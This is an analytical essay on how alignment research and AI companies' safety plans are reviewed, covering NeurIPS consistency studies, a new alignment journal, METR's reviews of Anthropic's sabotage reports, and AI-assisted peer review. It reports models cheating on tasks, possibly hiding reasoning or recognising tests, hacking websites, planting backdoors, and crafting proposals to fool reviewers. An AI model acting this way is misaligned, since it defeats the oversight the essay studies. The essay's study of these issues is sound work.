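Even experienced academic reviewers often disagree about whether to accept a paper. In 2014 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent 166 papers to two independent committees. Both accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

This is better than chance. If two committees each accept a fraction *a* of the papers at random, the share on which they disagree is

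2 × a × (1 − a)

The 2014 committees each accepted about 26%, so random decisions would have led them to disagree on about 39% of the papers.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. The organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again. The conference was much larger than in 2014, but its decisions were not noticeably less consistent.

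Agreement between committees doesn't prove that they are right, since they could share a bias. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores didn't correlate with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, though, and an influential alignment proposal may still be unsafe.

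Reviewers of alignment research might disagree even more often, because they differ about which problems matter. The judges in the AI Plans contest, for example, sometimes gave the same critique nearly opposite scores. But nobody appears to have sent a large set of alignment papers to two separate committees, so there is no comparable figure.

### A journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, is meant to be as fast as a forum and as thorough as a good academic journal. Its organisers include people who worked on the ILIAD proceedings, and its draft rules address several problems that earlier reviewers faced.

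To find reviewers who know the subject, the journal plans to announce each paper that passes an initial check. Any researcher can then nominate themselves or someone else to review it, and editors assess nominees like any other candidate. Authors can suggest reviewers too, but editors will typically invite at most one of these. Open nomination brings in people who want to read the paper, which is one of a forum's main strengths. However, outsiders can work out that the journal has rejected a paper if it is announced but never published, which may discourage some authors.

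Reviewers then discuss the paper confidentially with its authors, who don't know who the reviewers are. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. The organisers expect to let reviewers ask questions before writing their first full report, which might have prevented the misunderstanding with Kokotajlo.

One reviewer writes a public "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' own. It explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who might want to read it. In the instructions for a trial version, the suggested length was 150 to 500 words, and reviewers were told to describe weaknesses specifically. Authors don't have to agree with this abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't get an objectionable passage changed.

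Readers can learn more from a reviewer's abstract than from a simple decision to accept a paper, as an example from the trial shows. In a paper on decision theory, Demski asked when a decision-making system would want to modify itself. His own abstract described earlier results as unsatisfying because they needed strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, told readers that the new theorems also relied on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent could recognise each other and coordinate. Herrmann thought the paper's main contribution was making the concepts clearer, and that readers who wanted surprising mathematics might be disappointed.

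Rejected papers get no such abstract. If reviewers reject a proposal because they found a fatal counterexample, other researchers may never hear about the counterexample and could repeat the mistake. Under the draft rules, reviewers can adapt their comments and publish them elsewhere, but this would be extra work for them.

By early September 2026, the Alignment Journal had a board of eight senior editors and funding for its first year. It was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is therefore too early to say whether its reviews are faster or better than those elsewhere.

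Its scope also excludes many alignment proposals. A paper must make a claim, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument, that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Editors will reject agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and are currently unlikely to review work on governance. The debate protocols would probably qualify, but a company's whole plan for developing AI safely probably would not.

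### Paying reviewers

The journal's organisers expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. Their draft rule has four parts:

- Base pay is $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices.
- An excellent review earns double the base pay.
- The reviewer gets $100 for each week before a four-week deadline.
- The writer of the reviewer abstract gets another $300.

For a 20-page paper, base pay is $500. A standard review that arrives within three weeks is one week early and earns $600. An excellent review that arrives within two weeks and leads to the reviewer abstract earns

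2 × $500 + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

The payment rule rewards quality more than speed. A standard review of this paper after one week would earn $800, while an excellent one on the day of the deadline would earn $1,000. But whoever decides which reviews are excellent could skew the results. Editors might favour their friends, and if authors help to decide, reviewers may hesitate to criticise them. Paying by the page could also make editors prefer short papers, which the organisers think may be reasonable because long papers take more of a reviewer's time.

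They think about $3,000 per paper is a sensible average to spend on reviewers. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the reviews would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

Some reviewers can't accept the money, including many government employees and some foreign students. The journal would offer to donate their fees to a charity of their choice, though its organisers admit this is a much weaker incentive.

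The organisers tried a simpler scheme at ODYSSEY, the ILIAD conference held in August 2025. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the reviewer abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, the total was about $850:

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to continue the discussion after the conference. The journal may need to pay for the whole discussion, although the conference deadline may have motivated reviewers more than the money did. Authors and reviewers had very little conflict over the abstracts. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme. The trial also had no unpaid comparison group, so ODYSSEY shows that the process is workable but not that payment improved the reviews.

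The medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* tested paying reviewers by offering $250 to some of the people it invited and nothing to others. Those offered money were slightly more likely to agree and finished about a day sooner, but their reviews were no better. The Alignment Journal's policy of doubling its pay for excellent reviews might work differently, since a flat fee gives reviewers no reason to write better ones.

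The journal could also measure its consistency by sending some papers to two sets of reviewers. Doing this for 50 papers would cost about $150,000 in extra fees, at $3,000 each. If the two sets disagreed on 25% of the papers, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 37%. A small journal would need several years of results to compare its consistency with that of NeurIPS.

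The NeurIPS experiments also raise doubts about the journal's plan for awards. Its organisers want to accept a fairly wide range of papers and use awards to mark the best ones. If reviewers are better at spotting poor papers than at recognising good ones, choosing the winners will be the least reliable part of the process. The organisers already worry that editors would choose winners less transparently than reviewers choose which papers to accept.

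### Why critics may get less credit

A researcher who proposes a successful method may have their name attached to it for years. But when a critic finds a flaw early, the author may drop the idea, leaving nothing to cite. If the critique was private, only a few people know about it.

Critics who can publish their reviews may not think it is worth the effort. Rohin Shah expected public reviews to take far more work than private ones, and he guessed that his own public reviews had little value to anyone except the authors. He often wrote them with a particular person's views in mind, which made them less useful to strangers. He also said he would like someone to measure that value. If his guess is right, it is sensible for critics to keep their comments private.

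Prizes can change this, as the contests for ELK counterexamples and for critiques of iterated amplification did for a while. The Alignment Journal offers a more lasting incentive. Its editors want more negative results, including counterexamples and refutations of published work, so a critic could get a full publication for showing that someone else's method fails. Reviewers who sign an abstract would also get public credit.

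None of this proves that critics have lower status than proposers. Several critics of debate got public credit for their work, including co-authorship of a paper, but their critiques were successful. A researcher who spends a month checking a proposal and finds nothing wrong has also done something useful, and is even less likely to get credit for it.

Critics may also damage their relationships with colleagues and funders. Alignment researchers often know each other, apply to the same philanthropic funders and look for jobs at the same few organisations. Somebody who criticises a project may later need its leader's recommendation or its funder's money. The journal's organisers want reviewers to be anonymous during the discussion partly to protect junior researchers from reprisals. They give no examples, so it is hard to tell how common reprisals are, but fear of them may keep people silent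 even if they rarely happen.

### The case for anonymous critics, and against it

Anonymity lets people criticise a colleague or funder with less fear of the consequences. It also appears to make reviewers easier to find. In a 1999 randomised trial at the *British Medical Journal*, 35% of reviewers declined when told that the author would learn their names, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. Naming reviewers didn't make their reviews measurably better or worse.

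Anonymous reviewers can be lazy or unfair without damaging their reputations. The Alignment Journal plans to name reviewers when it accepts a paper, but this deals with only part of the problem. A reviewer who unjustly persuades the editors to reject a good paper stays anonymous, as the organisers acknowledge. A junior reviewer who criticises a famous researcher's paper will be named if the editors accept the paper, and with only two or three reviewers, the author could probably guess who had been the harshest.

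Anonymous critiques of named organisations on public forums are harder to judge. In 2023, authors using the name Omega published critical assessments of Redwood Research and Conjecture on the EA Forum. Such critics can discuss problems that employees or grant applicants wouldn't dare to raise under their own names. But readers can't check whether the critics work for a rival or have a personal grievance. One person could also post under several names and make a complaint look more widespread than it is. The organisation may struggle to reply to an accusation if the critics have removed details to hide their identities.

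How much a critic's anonymity matters depends on the claim. Anyone can follow the reasoning in a counterexample to a training method, so an anonymous one is as good as a signed one. But to believe an anonymous report that a research team hides its failed experiments, readers have to trust someone they know nothing about.

A journal editor can supply some of that trust, because they know who the reviewer is and can check their expertise and interests without naming them to the author. The Alignment Journal's organisers think readers will put some trust in even an unsigned abstract if the journal becomes known for choosing good reviewers. A forum could similarly ask a trusted person to verify an anonymous critic's background and show the criticised organisation a draft before publication. Both arrangements depend on the go-between being independent, which is difficult in a small field. The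 Alignment Journal had not yet settled its policy on conflicts of interest when it published its draft rules.

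## How are AI developers' own alignment plans reviewed?

The Alignment Journal probably won't review AI companies' whole plans, so other people have had to review them. The first reviewers were mostly forum commenters, who could read only what a company chose to publish. Since 2025, Anthropic and a few other companies have also shown outside evaluators some of their private evidence.

### OpenAI's plan of 2022

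OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described the company's goal as building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all remaining alignment problems. OpenAI planned to train models on human feedback, train other models to help people evaluate AI systems' work, and eventually have models do alignment research. According to The Decoder, the company expected fairly narrow systems to be good enough for that research and easier to align than AGI.

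*A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, written by Rob Bensinger, presents Yudkowsky and Soares's views on OpenAI's alignment plan. They disagreed with the plan but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. They thought that writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where others can check them. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. The post also challenged readers to write their own critiques of OpenAI's plan, an idea that first came from Yudkowsky. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, replied that he would be "very excited to see more critiques".

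One objection was that an AI assistant good enough to help with alignment would also help the rest of OpenAI build more powerful AI. Leike had already accepted much of this. In March 2022 he wrote that most experimental work on alignment resembles ordinary machine learning research, so by the time AI could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating machine learning research. But he expected that automation to happen whatever his team did, in which case building the assistant wouldn't change the overall pace. A critic answered that this argument gave a reason to use such assistants once they existed, but didn't explain why the outcome would be safe.

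Critics also complained that OpenAI's plan included no way to find out that it was failing. OpenAI admitted that its approach would be much less likely to work if aligning AGI turned out to be very different from aligning current systems, and that even the least capable model that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use. One commenter wanted OpenAI to publish such assumptions as predictions and commit to changing course if they proved false. This is especially important when models might be deceptive, because a company that improves its models until they seem aligned could stop before they are. When another commenter asked about inner alignment, an OpenAI researcher said he wasn't sure the approach would work in the worst case and hoped for a more robust plan.

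Leike published a longer defence, though he didn't expect it to persuade most of the forum's readers. He argued that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with help from AI. His critics pointed out that researchers already disagree about which alignment research is any good.

One commenter on OpenAI's alignment plan asked who had endorsed it. They thought the plan was irresponsible if the company's leaders had backed it, because it could speed up dangerous research even if it failed. They therefore guessed that only the alignment team had endorsed it, and that the team couldn't influence what the rest of the company built.

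In 2023, OpenAI restated its goal as building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which it would then run on a vast amount of computing power. It gave this work to a new Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, said publicly that safety had come second to new products. The critics of 2022 had mostly discussed whether the method could work. They said much less about whether OpenAI would keep supporting it, which would have been hard to judge from a published plan.

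### What METR could see in 2025

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, published in October 2025, was a much closer examination. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It covered nine ways this could happen, such as Opus 4 hiding flaws in code that a future misaligned model could exploit. It also made three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

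Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the level of risk without arguing that it met a limit set in advance. The report was also a rehearsal, since Opus 4 hadn't crossed the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would have required such a report. Anthropic (2025) therefore described it as "not currently load-bearing".

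METR began its official review on 20 August. Anthropic gave it the full, unredacted report, an internal team's draft review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the threshold. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model during training for reasoning openly about deception.

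To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist led to the review's most important discovery. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions, and Anthropic relies partly on reading the model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic revised parts of its report, and Bowman and colleagues say the exercise supported training changes meant to keep its models' reasoning honest and easy to monitor.

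### What METR disputed

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic argued that to hide a dangerous motive, Opus 4 would have to work out a strategy without writing any of it down, which seemed very unlikely. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal might not need a strategy, because it could come naturally to the model or be a habit learned in training. Recognising a test might be just as simple, so Opus 4 could have behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it knew they were tests.

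METR was also unconvinced by some of the evidence that Anthropic's auditors would catch a misaligned model. In earlier experiments, researchers had deliberately trained a model to misbehave, and auditors had identified the misbehaviour. But it was common, surprising and easy to trigger, so the experiments provided little evidence about whether auditors would notice something rare or subtle, which was METR's concern.

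METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much harm. An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the final version listed 12, three of them significant. Some of the final 12 were new, so the drop in the total doesn't show how many problems Anthropic fixed. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the review but didn't accept every concern, and thought more time for discussion might have settled some of the disagreements.

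METR could verify only part of what it was told. For instance, it couldn't check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also couldn't publish the answers to its checklist. It acknowledged that it had taken many claims on trust and that its methods wouldn't work against a developer who tried to game the review.

### A review with a gap in the middle

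In February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had serious doubts about Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. One of Anthropic's four main claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated this claim "Uncertain".

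METR found bad behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. While testing the capabilities of Anthropic's models, it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and checks for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but METR reasoned that if Anthropic had missed the cheating, it might also have missed worse behaviour.

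In a survey, 16 Anthropic employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Their answers were the strongest evidence that the model was too weak to be dangerous, but METR didn't think such a small survey would reliably catch new dangerous abilities.

METR could agree with the conclusion despite these gaps partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer who had to decide before the release would not have had it and would have been less confident.

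Anthropic revised its report within a week of receiving METR's draft. METR said the changes resolved two significant issues and six minor ones, and that it now fully agreed with a claim about training that it had previously only mostly accepted. METR was still uncertain whether the model could hide misaligned goals.

Some of the exchange was private, so readers have to trust METR's account of it. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed for 4% of them, but that people had checked these and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of secret sabotage had been flawed and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly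 more worried about errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR's next review was harsher. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

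Anthropic had again relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would have given the same answer as one who thought the chance was one in a thousand. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title and introduction referred to the safety threshold that the answers would help rule out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".

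At first, three of the 16 employees thought the model was likely to meet the threshold, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR's review of the sabotage report accepted that all five had changed their answers, but further correspondence showed that one had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

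This was a small mistake, and METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone. But METR missed the error the first time it examined the survey, and found it only after asking more questions about how Anthropic had followed up. Even then, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also argued that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out full automation of AI research. Even without full automation, AI might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. That could still speed up progress dramatically and create the same dangers. A better survey wouldn't have answered this objection.

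METR published the review on 8 May, nine weeks after starting it. By then Anthropic had written a risk update for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's conclusions didn't apply to that model.

### What nobody reviewed

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, disclosed a serious failure that began in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon hadn't worked for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, but a later search found no clear misuse.

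The failure was already under way when Anthropic wrote its February report, but Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. METR couldn't have corrected the original rating because it reviewed only the section on automated research, not those on biological and chemical weapons. Even a reviewer of those sections might have missed the problem, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging.

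In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", however. In March, METR had agreed with a rating of "very low" for a less capable model.

No outside organisation reviewed Anthropic's August report before its release. Anthropic asked a copy of one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model found one section more reassuring than the full record justified and criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published both the report and the model's review.

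Outsiders can still criticise the public version without private access. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the company's claims about misalignment one by one. He was glad that Anthropic had disclosed so much, but he doubted its assurance that it would notice a dangerous model. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. Zvi also objected that ruling out eight listed pathways to disaster doesn't rule out others.

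### When does Anthropic have to ask?

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, the company must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if both of these are true:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that there has been a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, probably because of automated AI research.
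- The public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic decides whether the first condition holds, and its executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the second does. The trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review at any time, but it hadn't done so for the August report. Zvi thought it should at least request one next time.

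The rules for required reviews are fairly strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The trust has to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The timetable is weaker because the full outside review will usually arrive after Anthropic's executives have made their decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may later require this.

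### Grading companies from the outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades several companies from A to F. The panel relies mostly on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. It grades each company on existential safety, among other subjects, which includes whether the company has a credible plan for keeping very capable systems under control. No company scored above a D for existential safety in the July 2025 edition.

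The index doesn't require the companies' permission, so it can include a company that refuses to give METR access. It also allows comparisons between companies, which a review of a single report can't. A low grade makes sense without inside knowledge if a company has told nobody how it would control a system smarter than its staff.

One objection is that the panel may end up grading how much a company publishes. A careful company that keeps its methods secret would look worse than a careless one that writes good reports. Public documents can also be incomplete. A panel reading Anthropic's February report couldn't have known that one survey answer was missing or that the biological filters were off. Anthropic itself hadn't realised how its training might have affected Opus 4's reasoning until METR asked. Disclosing such problems could even lower a company's grade, which would discourage disclosure.

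Grades also don't show the reasons for a disagreement. A grade of D could mean that the panel saw no plan, saw a bad one, or disagreed among themselves. METR, by contrast, judged that Anthropic was right but had inadequate evidence, and this made clear that the company needed to fix its survey and address partial automation.

### What gives a review force?

These reviews differ in what the reviewer could see, who could stop publication, and whether anything depended on the result:

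| Review | What the reviewer could see | Could the company block publication? | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4, 2025 | Full report, internal evidence, one interview | Anthropic checked it for confidential material | Nothing, as it was a rehearsal |
| METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Full report and answers to over two dozen questions | Yes | Not the release, which had already happened |
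| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Supplementary evidence and answers to questions | Yes | Not the release, which had already happened |
| Claude on the August 2026 report | Internal messages, documents and code | Yes | Not publication, which went ahead |
| AI Safety Index | Mostly public documents | No | The companies' reputations |

More access helped METR find problems, but the reviewer with the most access, Anthropic's own model, was also the least independent. METR has a milder version of this problem because it specialises in evaluating frontier models, so it needs companies to keep giving it access even if Anthropic doesn't pay it. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies' willingness to work with them, which rules out some of the most knowledgeable people.

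Anthropic never used its power to block METR's 2026 reviews, and METR agreed to just one change, rewording a minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. METR could also say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. But a veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. Its report on several companies earlier in 2026 had already gone further, giving the companies no right to approve the text. METR still warned that this pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

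In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could have spoken directly to the five survey respondents, or asked which platforms the biological filters covered, without waiting for the company to write a report. But they would also work every day beside the people they judge. How useful they are will depend on terms such as who can dismiss them and whether they can publish a concern while the company is still deciding what to do.

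OpenAI has also said that safety cases should come before further frontier training runs. This would give a review much more force, because a company could lose months of work if its argument failed. But reviewers would lose the evidence that METR found most reassuring in 2026, weeks of safe public use, because the model would not exist yet. They would have to rely much more on the company's own arguments, like those METR found inadequate in May. METR could still call the risk in that case very low because it had other evidence. Before a training run, the same weaknesses might leave a reviewer unable to say whether the risk was low, and the company would need to have decided beforehand whether that uncertainty was enough to stop the run.

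## Can AI systems review alignment research, and can people check the result?

Outside reviews like METR's can take weeks, and AI reviewers could work much faster. But AI systems can also produce research faster than people can read it. OpenAI's 2022 plan relied on people judging alignment research that AI had done, and how well that could work depends largely on whether judging an alignment idea is easier than producing one.

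### Is judging easier than producing?

Jan Leike thinks evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he points out that football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. His academic example is the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees agreed on 77% of their decisions about the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours altogether. Much of the committees' agreement would occur even if both chose papers at random, so the reviewers' judgment accounts for only part of the 77%.

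Leike also thinks that if alignment research were as hard to judge as to produce, a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else, and every developer would have to solve it again.

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims that judging is easier than producing in academic research, including alignment research. He accepts that there are exceptions. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is really yours. His example from alignment is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. An AI system could plant one in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. If the reviewer also couldn't safely run the code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

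John Wentworth argues that checking work seems generally easier than producing it only because people think of tasks where checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one in a single line, but no procedure can work out, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

A critic replied that a customer doesn't have to accept every possible program and can keep sending programs back until one obviously stops. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler.

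Wentworth answered that this doesn't work when the supplier is looking for cases that will fool the customer. He thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. His opponent said that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that people can usually confirm a flaw once somebody points it out. The opponent had looked at entries to a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they were explained.

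If an AI system reports a specific flaw in a proposal, a person can often check it, even if they would not have found it themselves. A report that there are no flaws is much harder to check. For example, a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) may survive every known counterexample and still fail on one that nobody has found. Obfuscated arguments are harder still to check, because nobody can point to the flaw.

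A commenter on Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* raised a related problem. Developers who select the alignment strategies that look best to reviewers will also select strategies that fool reviewers. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work and 20 have a fatal flaw that reviewers can't see. If the reviewers accept these 30 and correctly reject the other 970, they make the right decision 98% of the time, but two-thirds of the proposals they accept will fail.

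### Different kinds of alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. He distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a score improved | Making a model cheat less often on a benchmark |
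| Normal science | They compare the explanation with the data and test its predictions | Evans's experiments on emergent misalignment |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Christiano and colleagues' report on ELK |

Carlsmith's categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. He also counts checking mathematics as normal science, since mathematicians have reliable ways to do it.

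Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of judging similar work in physics and biology. He is more worried about conceptual research. Philosophers have argued for centuries without settling many of their main questions, though he thinks they often agree about which papers are good. The judges' scores in the AI Plans contest suggest that alignment researchers may not agree even about which work is good.

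People also judge a piece of work by what they know about how somebody produced it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer may catch a colleague's honest mistakes but miss an error that an AI system has deliberately hidden.

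Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental research first, then use it to improve how people judge conceptual research. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test whether AI assistance helps. A reader of his essay thought capabilities work would still have an advantage, because developers can ultimately measure success by something like revenue. They can also usually try again after a failure, which might not be possible after an undetected error in the argument that a powerful system is safe.

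### A trial of AI feedback on reviews

The best controlled evidence is about a more modest use of AI, helping people write better reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference that received 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The researchers randomly chose about half of the reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it.

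About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, an AI system privately suggested improvements. It looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. It didn't add new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions. One reviewer had asked only how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

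Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because the system gave no feedback on reviews it classed as already good. Reviewers revised at least 22% of all the reviews chosen for feedback, including those that received none.

Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't show that the average review improved by much. The revised reviews were also longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people judging reviews tend to favour long ones.

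The feedback also led to slightly longer discussions between authors and reviewers, but it didn't significantly change which papers the conference accepted. The system rarely corrected misunderstandings, because its designers told it to be certain before claiming that a reviewer was wrong. The trial is good evidence that AI can help reviewers explain their objections, but it didn't test whether AI can find a fatal flaw the reviewers missed.

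### Comparing AI reviews with experts' reviews

A pilot at another conference, AAAI-26, did use AI to find flaws. According to the Alignment Journal's organisers, each of 22,977 submissions received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine quality measures. The biggest advantages included finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, and often dwelt on trivial faults.

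The AI reviews did better on the question about detail than on the question about importance. Almost half of the reviewers said the AI had caught something people would struggle to catch, and about half said it had missed something people would notice. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. These are opinions about the reviews, and the pilot had no independent list of each paper's errors to check them against.

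The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate papers and can compare their ratings with an AI's. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a plan to have OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro assess 59 papers by the criteria the experts had used, such as strength of evidence and relevance to global priorities. The experts' evaluations were already public and the model might have seen them during training, so Reinstein and colleagues planned to repeat the comparison with papers whose evaluations hadn't been published yet.

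The Alignment Journal's organisers summarise very preliminary results in which the strongest models' overall ratings of papers matched experts' ratings about as closely as the experts' ratings matched one another. There were only 33 to 45 comparisons, so the true match could be considerably better or worse. The papers were in social science, where methods are more settled than in alignment. An AI system that agrees with experts will also share some of their mistakes.

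In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) made it easier for an AI to judge research plans by giving it part of the answer. They used a language model to turn each of thousands of published papers into a research goal and a list of ten things a good plan should include. One goal was to improve the instructions that tell AI systems how to use software tools. The list for that goal included a way to decide when to stop revising the instructions.

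Another model then learned to write plans. A copy of that model from before this training graded the plans using the list, which the model writing the plans couldn't see. A plan that properly met seven of the ten requirements would score 0.7. Long plans tend to meet more requirements by chance, so Goel and colleagues also limited their length.

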